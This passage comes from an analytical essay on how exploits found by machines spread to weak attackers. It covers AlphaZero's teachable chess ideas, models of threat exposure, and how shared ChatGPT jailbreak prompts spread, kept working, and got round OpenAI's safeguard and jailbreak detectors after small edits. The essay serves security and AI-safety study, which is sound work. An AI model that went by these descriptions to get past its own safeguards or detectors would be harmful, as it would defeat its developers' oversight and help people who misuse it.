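This produced many candidates, and Schut and colleagues used teachability to choose among them. For each candidate, they collected positions that fitted the idea and split them at random into a training set and a test set for a student. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that could play chess but chose the finished program's move in fewer than 20% of these positions. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. Fifty passes through a small set of examples taught the student as much about an idea as AlphaZero had learned from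 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play, so teaching an idea took much less training than discovering it, at least between machines.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The paper links the cut to the choice of student, which had to be ignorant of the idea but otherwise as advanced as possible, so the rejected ideas weren't necessarily impossible to teach. A further test removed 27.1% of the remainder because they weren't distinctive enough of AlphaZero's games compared with human ones, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

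The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve 12 or 16 puzzles based on three or four of the ideas. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. They saw only examples of each idea, without a name or description.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
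| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The paper prints the last score as 7 of 15, but the gain of 6 percentage points printed beside it fits 7 of 16.) Overall, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. They improved on eight of the 13 ideas, did the same on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose a natural bishop move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn advance weakened Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later and come out ahead. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this idea before studying it, and two of four afterwards. The grandmasters called the positions "very complicated", and even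 after seeing AlphaZero's solutions, they described one idea as "hard to spot".

### What four grandmasters can show about ordinary people

All four players improved, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Schut and colleagues call it only a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But scores rose on eight ideas and fell on two, and the players solved 11 more puzzles in total. With those results, a standard error calculated across the 13 ideas can't be below about 0.32. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, and the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves in general rather than the specific ideas. The researchers controlled for general improvement in the machine student by also training it on random positions, but they made no similar comparison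 for the grandmasters.

If the gains are real, they show that some people can learn some machine-found ideas from a dozen or so examples, but not how many people could. These players rank in the top 0.004% of rated players worldwide, and they already knew why a pawn move in front of the king might matter 5 moves later. An ordinary club player would need that explained first, and might still be unable to calculate the moves that follow.

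The study by Schut and colleagues doesn't show that ordinary people would fail with simpler discoveries. The researchers looked for ideas new to expert chess players, who have had centuries to find the easy ones. In a newer or less studied system, a program may find an exploit as simple as counting the fives in a deck of cards.

A strong program's best ideas may also be the hardest to describe. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined another chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human ideas, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers that drive its best play. An explanation in familiar terms could therefore leave out what makes a move work.

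For a threat model, the filter may matter more than the grandmasters' scores, because it let the researchers search many candidates with little effort for the few that transfer easily. Even if only a small share of machine-found exploits are teachable, someone with a long list of exploits needs only one that is. But the filter measured how well another version of AlphaZero could learn, which is at best a rough guide to what a person can learn. The grandmasters made no progress on five of the 13 ideas that passed it.

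### What written instructions leave out

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed scientists at British laboratories who were trying to build a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. Published papers described the design, but Collins reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that no laboratory had built a working laser from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had all been in contact with people who already had a working one, though such contact did not guarantee success.

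Collins explained this with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, meaning things people know how to do but haven't put into words, or can't. Sometimes even the experts don't know which details matter. In the TEA laser, certain wires had to be short, which a circuit diagram doesn't show. Someone who copied the layout of a working laser could get this right without realising it mattered.

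Instructions for an exploit can also leave out something essential. The first short instructions for beating KataGo covered how to surround the loop of stones but not how to get KataGo to build one. The speedrunner who got the flagpole glitch to work on a console in 2016 was using their own method, and found afterwards that they had made the crucial jump differently from how they had planned. Anyone following the original plan would have lacked that detail, because the speedrunner didn't know it when they made the plan.

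Collins's result would imply that publishing a written description of an exploit does little to help a weak attacker, but it probably applies less to software. Copies of a program are identical, without the unnoticed differences that can arise between two lasers built from the same diagram. If the exploit is itself a program or a block of text, a person can copy it without any skill. Where skill does matter, people can now learn it from more than text.

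Video preserves details that the performer didn't think to mention. The flagpole thread links to two tutorials, and its author recommends one as quicker and simpler. The thread also links to a practice version of the game, and players use save states, which return them instantly to the moment before a trick. They can repeat the hard few seconds hundreds of times, see how each attempt went, and lose little time when they fail. This kind of practice requires a copy of the target. Anyone can download KataGo, but an attacker may have no private copy of a company's internal system to practice on. Practice also takes time. Tetris players had videos, emulators and a spreadsheet, and still needed years to become fast enough.

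An AI tutor can go further by responding to what the learner does. Go professionals, for example, have trained with superhuman programs since soon after AlphaGo's win in 2016. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), AlphaGo's lead researcher, David Silver, recalls that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the standard opening patterns people play in the corners, then replaced some of them with its own. He says professionals studied the new patterns, which became the norm in top competitions. Silver is describing the influence of his own work, but other research also points to a change in how professionals play.

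*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) analysed professional games from 1980 to 2026. It measured how strongly the fate of each part of the board depended on the others, and found that after 2016 professionals left more connected fights unresolved, much as strong programs do. But the trend began after 2008, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals, so AlphaGo can't be the whole explanation. Professionals also absorbed only part of the programs' skill. In close games, their error rate rose steadily as these fights accumulated, while the programs' stayed low.

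These learners were professionals who practised every day for years. A beginner can get the same move-by-move evaluations from KataGo, but KataGo doesn't explain why a move loses 3 points. Chatbots can explain in words and answer follow-up questions, which could help beginners more than experts, but neither the chess study nor the Go studies tested chatbots as teachers.

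## How does a threat model change once weak attackers can use the exploit?

Suppose a program finds a flaw in software that thousands of small companies run, and someone publishes an explanation ordinary people can follow. Each company's threat model describes who might attack it, how many such people there are, what skill and access they need, what they want, what resources an attack takes and how likely they are to get caught. The explanation greatly changes some parts of this model and barely changes others.

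### Going through the lines

The threat model's entry for attacker skill changes most, because attackers now only have to follow instructions. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, Schneier (2026) says computers have been widening that gap for decades. In 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier thinks this was partly bravado, but breaking into systems did take skill then. The number of possible attackers grew as ready-made tools spread to people with little skill of their own, known as script kiddies.

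Explaining an exploit increases the number of attackers, but only up to the number of people who both want to attack and can carry it out. That number can stay very small. Instructions for crashing Tetris were public for years before anyone had the hand speed to follow them.

The new attackers may also be different kinds of people from the old ones. Schneier points out that any doctor knows how to poison someone, and argues that murderous doctors are rare because their long training also instils a moral code. People who get the ability from a tool skip that training. The argument is weaker for hacking, because much of the training happened outside any profession. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how novices in the 1990s learned in underground communities that prized technical mastery and distrusted authority. It isn't obvious that people who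 skip that apprenticeship will behave worse.

Attackers' motives and access mostly stay the same. An explanation of an exploit doesn't give anyone a grudge or a debt, although news that the exploit is easy may tempt people who would never have looked for a hard one. Access still depends on the target, since anyone online can reach a public website but only someone at the door can use a flaw in its lock.

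The cost line splits in two. Discovery cost drops to almost nothing for everyone except the finder, while execution cost remains. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple formula for what an attack is worth to a criminal:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the vulnerability and developing the exploit.

They note that an exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not 1,000 times less. Criminals have therefore mostly left small programs alone. Suppose, with made-up figures, that an attack would earn $2 from each of 10,000 users, or $20,000, but developing the exploit would take $50,000 of expert work. The attack would lose money. A free explanation of the exploit removes the $50,000 expense, so the attack becomes profitable for anyone who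 can carry it out for less than $20,000. Owners of obscure software may thus have the most to lose from such explanations, because the high cost of discovering exploits was much of their protection.

The risk of getting caught doesn't fall much, since instructions for breaking in don't have to cover how to hide afterwards. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported that many early attackers who used AI still left servers exposed and hid their activity poorly. Defenders can also learn what the attack looks like by reading a public explanation. But police have limited time, so each attacker may be less likely to be investigated when there are many of them.

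### A simple model of exposure

The two quantities that matter most are the number of people who can use the exploit and how long targets stay open to it. Multiplying them gives a rough measure of exposure:

exposure = capable attackers × time during which targets stay unpatched.

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Of 100,000 people with a motive, 0.1% can use the exploit unaided, which is 100 people. After an explanation 5% can, which is 5,000. Owners patch half of the remaining targets every 30 days, so the share still open after *t* days is 2^(−*t*/30). The average target then stays open for 30/ln 2, or about 43 days. (This is longer than 30 days because some owners patch very late.)

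An explanation of the exploit raises exposure from about 4,300 attacker-days per target (100 attackers × 43 days) to about 216,000. The flaw and the speed of patching are the same in both cases, so the fifty-fold increase comes entirely from the larger number of people who can use the exploit.

If the explanation comes out 60 days later, only a quarter of the targets are still open by then, and exposure from that point on is about 54,000. The 100 skilled attackers add about 3,200 during the wait, for a total of roughly 57,000. The delay removes almost three quarters of the exposure, but only because owners use it to patch, so it helps much less when they patch slowly.

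| Patching | No explanation | Explanation at once | Explanation after 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of remaining targets every 30 days | 4,300 | 216,000 | 57,000 |
| Half of remaining targets every 180 days | 26,000 | 1,300,000 | 1,040,000 |
| No patch, counting the first year only | 36,500 | 1,825,000 | 1,531,000 |

With no patch, the delay only postpones the harm. Exposure over the first year is 16% lower, but from day 60 it grows by 5,000 attacker-days per day, the same rate as it would have from day one without the delay. The delay still helps if someone uses the time to write a patch, or if the owner was going to retire the system anyway.

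The least certain input is the increase from 0.1% to 5%. Nobody counted how many people tried the Go exploit and failed, and records for other exploits are equally poor. If an explanation raised the share to only 0.5%, exposure would rise to about 22,000, a tenth of the figure in the table.

The model also assumes that attackers start on the first day, which they often don't. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports figures from the security company VulnCheck showing that the median time from a flaw's disclosure to a confirmed attack was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 the year before. At the model's faster patching rate, 16% of targets would still be unpatched after 80 days and 6% after 120, so attackers who start 40 days sooner would find two and a half times as many.

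### Fifty times the attackers, but how much more harm?

Harm can grow more slowly than exposure, which measures opportunity. In the summary of a talk on TV Worldwide, Cormac Herley, a Microsoft researcher who studies the economics of online crime, argues that independent attackers "compete for the same victims", which reduces what each of them earns.

A second illustrative calculation gives an idea of the size of this effect. There are 10,000 targets, and owners patch half of those remaining every 30 days, as before. Every ten days, each attacker picks one target at random from the full list. The attack works if the owner hasn't patched and no other attacker got there first. The share of targets that attackers eventually break into is

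*a* / (*a* + *p*),

where *p* is the daily rate at which owners patch (0.023) and *a* is the daily rate at which attackers try any given target (0.001 with 100 attackers and 0.05 with 5,000). The 100 attackers break into about 415 targets and the 5,000 into about 6,840. Fifty times as many attackers do about 16 times as much harm.

With a million targets instead of 10,000, attackers rarely compete for the same one. Once weak attackers can use the exploit, the number of targets broken into rises from about 430 to 21,200, and the harm grows 49-fold. Competition therefore protects people only when attackers are close to running out of targets, and there is good evidence that they usually aren't.

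### Why most vulnerable people are never attacked

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) starts from the fact that most people ignore most security advice and still escape regular harm. The traditional threat model can't explain this because it assumes one defender and one determined attacker who will try everything, so any gap is fatal. But the internet had two billion users when Herley was writing, so even with two million attackers, which he considered a very high figure, there would be 1,000 users for each attacker.

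An attacker who wants money has to choose a victim, break in and turn the access into cash. The average gain, counting failed attempts, must exceed the average cost of all three steps. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of using a dog's name to get into its owner's bank account. This occasionally works, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the few accounts they opened would be worth.

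Some attacks, such as spam, avoid this problem because they cost little more for a million victims than for a thousand. Herley thinks everyone has to defend against these attacks, but that they are a highly visible minority of attack types. Most others take effort for each victim, so the attacker has to know in advance which people are worth attacking. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts, they need a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among worthwhile victims as among everyone else. Signs that strong are hard to find. After decades of research and millions of examples, mammograms are only about 14 times as likely to flag a woman with cancer as a woman without it.

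Turning access into money was harder still. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so a thief needs "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in an irreversible form. A thief can use each mule for only one or two transfers. Herley concludes that the supply of mules, rather than the supply of passwords, limited the business of stealing bank passwords.

An explanation of an exploit helps an attacker break in, but usually doesn't help them choose victims or get paid. If those steps account for most of the effort and expense, then fifty times as many people who can break in will not produce fifty times as many thefts. The 5,000 capable attackers in the model may include only a few hundred who could make a living from theft, and the rest will lose interest.

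Herley's argument covers only attackers who want money. Someone who wants to embarrass a company or destroy its files only needs to get in. Getting paid has also become easier than it was in his examples. He cites a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its owners $2.7 million. Sanabria (2026), in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, mentions an extortion group that made $200 million in six months. Extortionists don't need a stolen bank account, because the victim pays them directly.

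Attackers still don't exploit most vulnerabilities. VulnCheck counted 1,061 vulnerabilities found with the help of AI in the first half of 2026, according to CyberScoop. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. The true share is probably higher, because the 14 include only confirmed attacks and the flaws from May and June had been public for just a few weeks.

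### The passwords that Uber's attackers never used

In 2016 two young men, Vasile Mereacre and Brandon Glover, stole the data of 57 million Uber users. They took email addresses and passwords that had leaked from other companies, tried them on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and found a key to Uber's data storage. Mereacre later testified, according to Courthouse News, that they had copied the method from attacks they read about in online forums, so the exploit was teachable.

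Sanabria says they also hired a programmer to write a script that tested the leaked passwords. The U.S. Attorney's Office says in *Florida Man And Canadian National Plead Guilty To Hacking/Extortion Conspiracy* (2019) that they passed Uber's credentials to a "technically proficient hacker", who located the files. Uber paid them $100,000 to delete the data and keep quiet.

According to Sanabria, the script found more than 100,000 working credentials, and the pair ranked the companies by the popularity of their websites, with Uber first. Sanabria says they used only one other set before their arrest, which left 99.997% unused. That percentage is slightly too high. Courthouse News' *Former Uber security chief details hunt for hackers behind 2016 data breach* quotes an investigator's report that names StubHub and Angie's List as further victims, and the guilty pleas also cover Lynda.com, a training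 site. Even if the pair used ten sets, 99.99% went unused. The 100,000 figure is less certain, because Sanabria is its only source.

Sanabria's explanation is that there are too many easy targets and too few attackers to work through them. The case fits this reasonably well. Two people had to pick victims, search their files and haggle by email, and the haggling with Uber alone took three weeks.

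However, the leftover credentials may not have been worth much. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that attackers who put effort into each victim need a few very valuable victims whom they can recognise from outside. A ranking by popularity picks out exactly those victims and leaves a long list of companies that would pay little or nothing.

The pair also got caught. They used an alias and disguised their internet addresses, but Uber persuaded them to sign a confidentiality agreement online, which revealed an undisguised address. Uber's investigators followed it to a hosting company, then to an old forum post, a Bitcoin payment and an email account, and had Glover's name by 16 December, about a month after the first demand. Uber confronted both men in early January 2017, and that month they stopped writing to LinkedIn, Lynda.com's owner, which had paid them nothing.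 The forum posts had taught them how to get in, but they had to work out for themselves how to collect $100,000 from a large company without revealing who they were.

### If labour was the bottleneck

If Sanabria is right, many organisations have been safe mainly because attackers didn't have time to attack them, and that protection disappears when attackers' labour becomes cheap or plentiful. Each new attacker would work on openings nobody else was using, so harm would grow almost in proportion to the number of attackers, as in the million-target calculation above.

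Machines can also do the labour. Sanabria describes criminals who gave an AI agent called Cairn instructions as crude as "fetch credit cards". It failed about 90% of the time and cost them $4.17 per target, or about $50 per success. At those prices, trying 100,000 openings would cost $417,000 and produce around 8,300 break-ins. They would profit if the average break-in earned more than $50. This estimate is only a rough guide, because Cairn was attacking websites and had no list of working passwords.

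Criminals have had to choose between attacking many victims in the same way and studying a few closely. Carlini and colleagues expect cheap machine labour to remove this trade-off too. A language model can read each victim's files and work out what that person would pay most to keep private, which makes many more victims worth attacking.

The best evidence against this picture comes from Hughes and colleagues, who searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and read a sample of 3,202 threads. They found that ready-made attack scripts were already plentiful, and that novices got little from AI coding tools by comparison. In their view, criminals' success had been limited by the dull work of administration, customer management and getting the money out, and by markets so crowded that each scam earned less, but never by coding. If weak attackers already have more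 scripts than they can use profitably, one more explanation of an exploit won't add much.

Most of these posts date from before 2026, and the people who benefit most from a new method have good reason not to post about it. The findings also conflict less with Sanabria's than they first seem to, because administration and haggling are labour too. Attackers still have to do that work after an exploit is explained to them. An AI agent might do it for them, though not yet reliably. In one extortion case that Axios describes, the AI may have invented the Bitcoin address for the ransom, which would have left the attacker unable to receive the money.

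### When attackers have the machine too

In the threat model so far, weak attackers need someone to explain the exploit to them. They may not need an explanation if they can run the program that found the exploit. Schneier expects freely downloadable AI models to pass from person to person as hacking tools once did, without the restrictions that companies build into their own products, so he doesn't expect those restrictions to work in the long term.

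Maintainers of free software have already seen that separate searches often find the same flaw. Willy Tarreau, a maintainer of the free operating system Linux, said its security list used to get two or three reports a week but by spring 2026 was getting five to ten a day, most of them correct (quoted in Willison, 2026). Some were duplicates every day, which had "never happened before." Another Linux maintainer, greg k-h (2026), wrote that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to fix it. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) wrote that about a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, had more than one report. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, concluded that bugs found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret" (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list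 almost entirely unmanageable*).

In the model, this raises the number of people who can attack without an explanation. Suppose 3,000 of the 100,000 people can get a machine to find and use the flaw for them, instead of 100. Exposure is then about 130,000 without an explanation and 216,000 with one, so publishing the explanation less than doubles exposure, where before it multiplied it by fifty. Delaying publication by 60 days lowers exposure to about 151,000, a cut of 30% instead of almost three quarters.

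We can't use duplicate reports to check whether 3,000 is roughly right, because they come from people who want flaws fixed and who point similar tools at the same famous projects. A flaw in a program that few people examine may have only one finder for a long time, but attackers who find flaws don't report them. Bachmeyer (2026) argues in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that a maintainer can never know who else ran the same tool and kept quiet, so the maintainer should publish the fix quickly instead of agreeing to a period of secrecy.

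How much protection secrecy gives depends largely on how hard it is to repeat the search that found the exploit. Few of the people who later tried the ring attack in Go could have trained the adversary themselves, so without the paper and the forum posts they would have had nothing to copy. But secrecy gives very little protection against a flaw that turns up whenever someone asks a common AI model to check a file.

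Even an expensive discovery becomes easier to repeat once a patch is out, because attackers can see from the patch where to look. Bagnall notes that AI makes it easier to build an exploit from a patch or an announcement, and sees this as a reason to coordinate fixes. Withholding the explanation then does little to limit the number of capable attackers, but owners can still reduce how long their systems stay vulnerable. If they patched half of the remaining targets every 15 days instead of every 30, exposure would halve, whether attackers learned the exploit from a person or a machine.

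## How fast do jailbreaks spread from their finders to ordinary users?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Many are blocks of ordinary text that anyone can copy and paste. People have shared them online since soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Many of those posts are public and dated, so researchers can trace an exploit from the people who found it towards people who couldn't have found it themselves.

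### A year of shared prompts

The main measurement comes from *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which collected 15,140 prompts, the texts people type into a chatbot, from December 2022 to December 2023. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing data sets. *Do Anything Now* counted 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, relying largely on users' own tags.

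Most people who shared jailbreaks seem to have been amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted one, 632 did so only once. Just 28 accounts kept posting for more than 100 days, sharing about nine prompts each. The busiest, a Discord account, refined and posted 36 prompts over 250 days.

Many of the prompts were variants of each other. Shen and colleagues scored each pair by the number of character changes needed to turn one into the other, then used a program to sort similar prompts into 131 groups, which the paper calls "communities". About nine in ten groups had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small groups appeared in two places, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days from the first posting to the last. The larger groups averaged seven places, 24 accounts and 208 days. Three of the 11 largest were still gaining new prompts when the collection ended in December 2023, so the larger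 groups' true average lifespan is longer than 208 days.

Shen and colleagues' own tests give little support to their suggestion that some prompt families spread widely because they worked better. On GPT-3.5, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, 55 prompts from the large families succeeded 68.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% for 129 prompts from the small families. The large families also lasted longer partly because a family with more prompts will usually cover a longer period.

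### From Discord to everyone else

The best-known jailbreak family grew out of a prompt called DAN, which first appeared on one Reddit forum on 8 January 2023. Variants began to appear on other forums and on Discord on 9 February. New families usually reached websites last, on average 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord.

The 23 days measure how long jailbreaks took to move from one place to another, not how long they took to reach other people. The largest of the three Reddit forums had 2.3 million accounts, and anyone reading it could copy a jailbreak the day someone posted it. The delay matters more to someone who doesn't follow such forums and just searches for a list of working prompts.

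Even that gap narrowed during the year. From September 2023, websites supplied more than three quarters of the new jailbreaks, and two of the large families appeared only on FlowGPT, a prompt-sharing site. Shen and colleagues saw people there packaging a jailbreak with a chatbot as a ready-made service, which visitors can use without copying or understanding the jailbreak.

One family of jailbreak prompts, which Shen and colleagues named "Anarchy", took much longer to spread. It began on Discord in April 2023 and took 109 days to reach websites and 142 to reach Reddit. Discord users had explicitly asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection, so the researchers think the delay may have been intentional. The last new prompt in the family appeared 17 days after the family reached Reddit. That timing is consistent with the members' fear of publicity, but it may be a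 coincidence, since families that weren't kept secret also faded.

If the polite requests caused the delay, they kept the prompts off websites for nearly five times as long as usual. The study probably underestimates how much secrecy can slow the spread of jailbreaks. The researchers found the Discord servers through a public directory, so they missed groups that don't advertise, and they couldn't measure a delay for jailbreaks that never leaked.

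### Votes, favourites and old detectors

Posting dates show when a jailbreak became available, but not how many people wanted it. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) roughly estimated demand from votes on JailbreakChat, a website that listed jailbreaks and let users vote each one up or down. The researchers recovered 188 archived copies of the site's data from February to December 2023 and used them to track the vote counts of 76 prompts.

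The votes are real, but the daily use that the paper derives from them is simulated. For each day, the researchers drew ten jailbreaks at random. Each draw had an equal chance of coming from an imaginary novice, who goes by a prompt's total votes, or an imaginary experienced user, who goes by how fast the votes are rising. If *vᵢ* is the number of upvotes minus downvotes for prompt *i*, then

chance that a novice picks prompt *i* = *vᵢ* / (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + …)

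and the experienced user's formula is the same with the rate of change, d*vᵢ*/d*t*, in place of *vᵢ*. Negative values count as zero.

Suppose there are only two prompts. The first has 900 net votes and is gaining 10 a day, and the second has 100 and is gaining 30 a day. The novice picks the first prompt 90% of the time and the experienced user picks it 25% of the time, so it makes up 57.5% of that day's draws on average.

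In the simulated year, a few prompts grew to dominate the daily draws, and the favourites changed over time. This pattern comes from the real votes, but its strength depends on the assumption that people choose prompts in proportion to their votes. The simulation also can't show how quickly a prompt caught on, because it leaves out each prompt until the day its votes peaked.

*WildChat* (2024), a collection of a million logged exchanges with ChatGPT, contains many exact copies of popular jailbreaks circulating online. 56 users sent one such prompt a total of 408 times, and it worked 61% of the time. But Piet and colleagues found only 54 reusable jailbreaks in about 19,700 prompts from these logs, or 0.3%. They read only the 1,200 prompts that had drawn a toxic answer from a test model, so they will have missed some.

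They also checked by hand 2,674 prompts labelled as jailbreaks in the data from Shen and colleagues. This number is presumably higher than 1,405 because it counts the same text again when it appears in another place or on another date. Only about 900 were jailbreaks that a person could combine with any request. Another 1,036, all from FlowGPT, each served a single purpose, often to get a chatbot to write explicit stories. Part of the apparent move to websites may therefore have been a rise in prompts for explicit fiction, which matter much less to a threat model.

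Chatbot companies can screen prompts with a detector, a separate program that tries to block jailbreaks before the chatbot answers them. Piet and colleagues trained one on the first month of their data and did not retrain it. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. These rates come from the researchers' mixture of simulated draws and collected prompts, not real traffic.

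With a limit of one harmless prompt blocked in every 1,000, the detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period when it was retrained every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels, against 95.8% when it was left alone. Retraining worked because shared jailbreaks changed slowly, so each week's new ones resembled earlier ones. When thousands of people copy the same few texts, a defender has to recognise only those texts and their close variants.

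The test assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to get around it. When Piet and colleagues tried the retrained detector on two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak missing from its training data, it caught only 10% and 14% of the ones that had produced harmful answers.

### How long does a shared prompt keep working?

A prompt can stay online long after it stops working. Shen and colleagues found five that succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days. To see how long prompts keep working, they tested the same prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5 released during 2023. The table shows success rates for questions OpenAI's policies did not allow the model to answer.

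| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Large families, average | Large families, best prompt | Small families, average | Small families, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The jailbreak prompts worked about as well on the June version of the model as on the March version, but most failed on the November version. Adding a typical jailbreak to a question now made the model less likely to answer it. It even refused to add one and one when the question came with a failed jailbreak. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard, which seems to have reacted to the jailbreak text regardless of the question.

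The safeguard was also easy to bypass. Small changes to the prompts raised the success rate of the best one from the large families from 47.7% back up to 85.7%. Three unaltered prompts from small families, two of them from Discord, still worked more than 80% of the time. In 2023, then, a popular prompt could work for months before failing, and slightly altered versions could keep working after that. People who could alter a prompt therefore had an advantage over those who could only paste it.

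More recent figures are lower, but they come from weaker studies. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) collected 198 prompts from Discord, Reddit, GitHub and other forums between January and May 2025 and tested them on nine commercial models. About 2% of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.6% on GPT-4.5 to 4.1% on Claude 4 Sonnet. The researchers first altered each prompt in 71 ways, so this is not the success rate of the prompts as posted. Another table in the paper gives success rates of 11% and 17% for two halves of the collection, which is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 2%.

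Even with a 2% success rate, a copier may succeed by trying many prompts. If 50 different prompts each had an independent 2% chance of working, there would be a 64% chance that at least one worked (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The true chance is lower because a model that refuses one prompt will often refuse similar ones. The company is also more likely to notice repeated attempts.

We don't know how long a shared jailbreak survives on the models of late 2026. Gasmi and colleagues designed their system to retest prompts after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, but their results cover only the first test. The closest recent measurement is of a different attack, in which someone plants instructions in a web page for an AI model to read. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports that such instructions, taken from real pages, worked in 5 of 800 trials on closed commercial models (0.6%) and in 50 of 1,200 trials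 on small models (4.2%). Most jailbreaks a person could copy from a public page today would probably fail on a leading model, but this is a guess based on evidence about a different attack, and we can infer little from it about jailbreaks that people keep private.

### Can someone without expertise use or adapt one?

When a copied jailbreak stops working, its user has to find another or change it. *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied how well people can write their own. The 92 participants had all used ChatGPT before. Half rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or less out of 10, and the researchers counted them as novices and the rest as experts. Everyone had to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story, with as many attempts as they liked. The researchers explained what a jailbreak was but gave no examples.

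Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking for the story directly, and the model refused. Then 21 made minor changes to the request, which also failed. Many novices eventually succeeded, and some found approaches the researchers had not seen in 448 jailbreaks collected from the internet. Other novices got only refusals.

Novices could succeed, but the experts did so more often and got more detailed answers. Yu and colleagues play down this gap when they emphasise that people often succeeded regardless of expertise. Most of the experts imitated jailbreaks they already knew, sometimes reusing the same names and phrases. Part of their advantage therefore probably came from having seen what other people had posted, which a novice could learn by reading the same forums.

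The half of participants who could ask ChatGPT for help with their wording did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). An AI system working alone did much better at repairing failed attempts. Yu and colleagues gave it 766 from the study and let it revise each one up to 100 times, and it got 729 to work.

The study measures something close to the effort needed to discover a jailbreak, which was already low for a simple one in 2023. It doesn't directly measure the effort needed to use a shared jailbreak, because nobody was given one to copy or repair. The experts' imitations come closest to testing adaptation, but their expertise was self-rated.

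A later contest suggests that people can still sometimes succeed when they can adjust to the model's replies. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) reports success rates of 9.4% to 17.2%, depending on the type of jailbreak participants tried. These rates are well above the 2% for altered forum prompts, although the models and tasks were different.

### Bans and referral links

The audience for jailbreaks grew after Shen and colleagues' study. The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had 13,500 accounts when they collected their data. It had more than 229,000 when Reddit banned it on 18 December 2025, according to the technology site PiunikaWeb (2025), though many members may only have been curious. The social network X also changed its terms to forbid jailbreaking from 15 January 2026.

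PiunikaWeb reported that within hours of the ban, former members were filling up Discord servers and some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms. Nobody seems to have measured how this affected the spread of jailbreaks. The Anarchy prompts suggest that the move could slow it, since a casual user is less likely to come across a Discord server than a large public forum. But developers also read public forums, so after the move they may learn about new jailbreaks later and leave them unpatched for longer.

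There is also little evidence on how people resell jailbreaks. The nearest measurement concerns apps that create fake intimate images of real people without their consent. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) describes how users promote these apps on Reddit with referral links, in a system resembling multi-level marketing. The ten posts with referral links that got the most replies drew 2,091 in total, and 49% of those replies linked to commercial apps. None of the ten posters who got the most replies were among the ten who posted most often, so banning the most frequent posters would have left the most influential ones in place.

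Removing an app didn't necessarily remove the service. In one exchange from October 2025, a user asked why an app had stopped working. One person replied that another app used to come back after removals, and someone else posted a referral link to an alternative. If people sell access to jailbroken chatbots in the same way, customers don't need the prompt or an explanation of it, and the seller has a reason to fix the jailbreak whenever it fails. It is far from certain that they do, because an image app and a jailbreak are different products.

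### Most of these jailbreaks came from people

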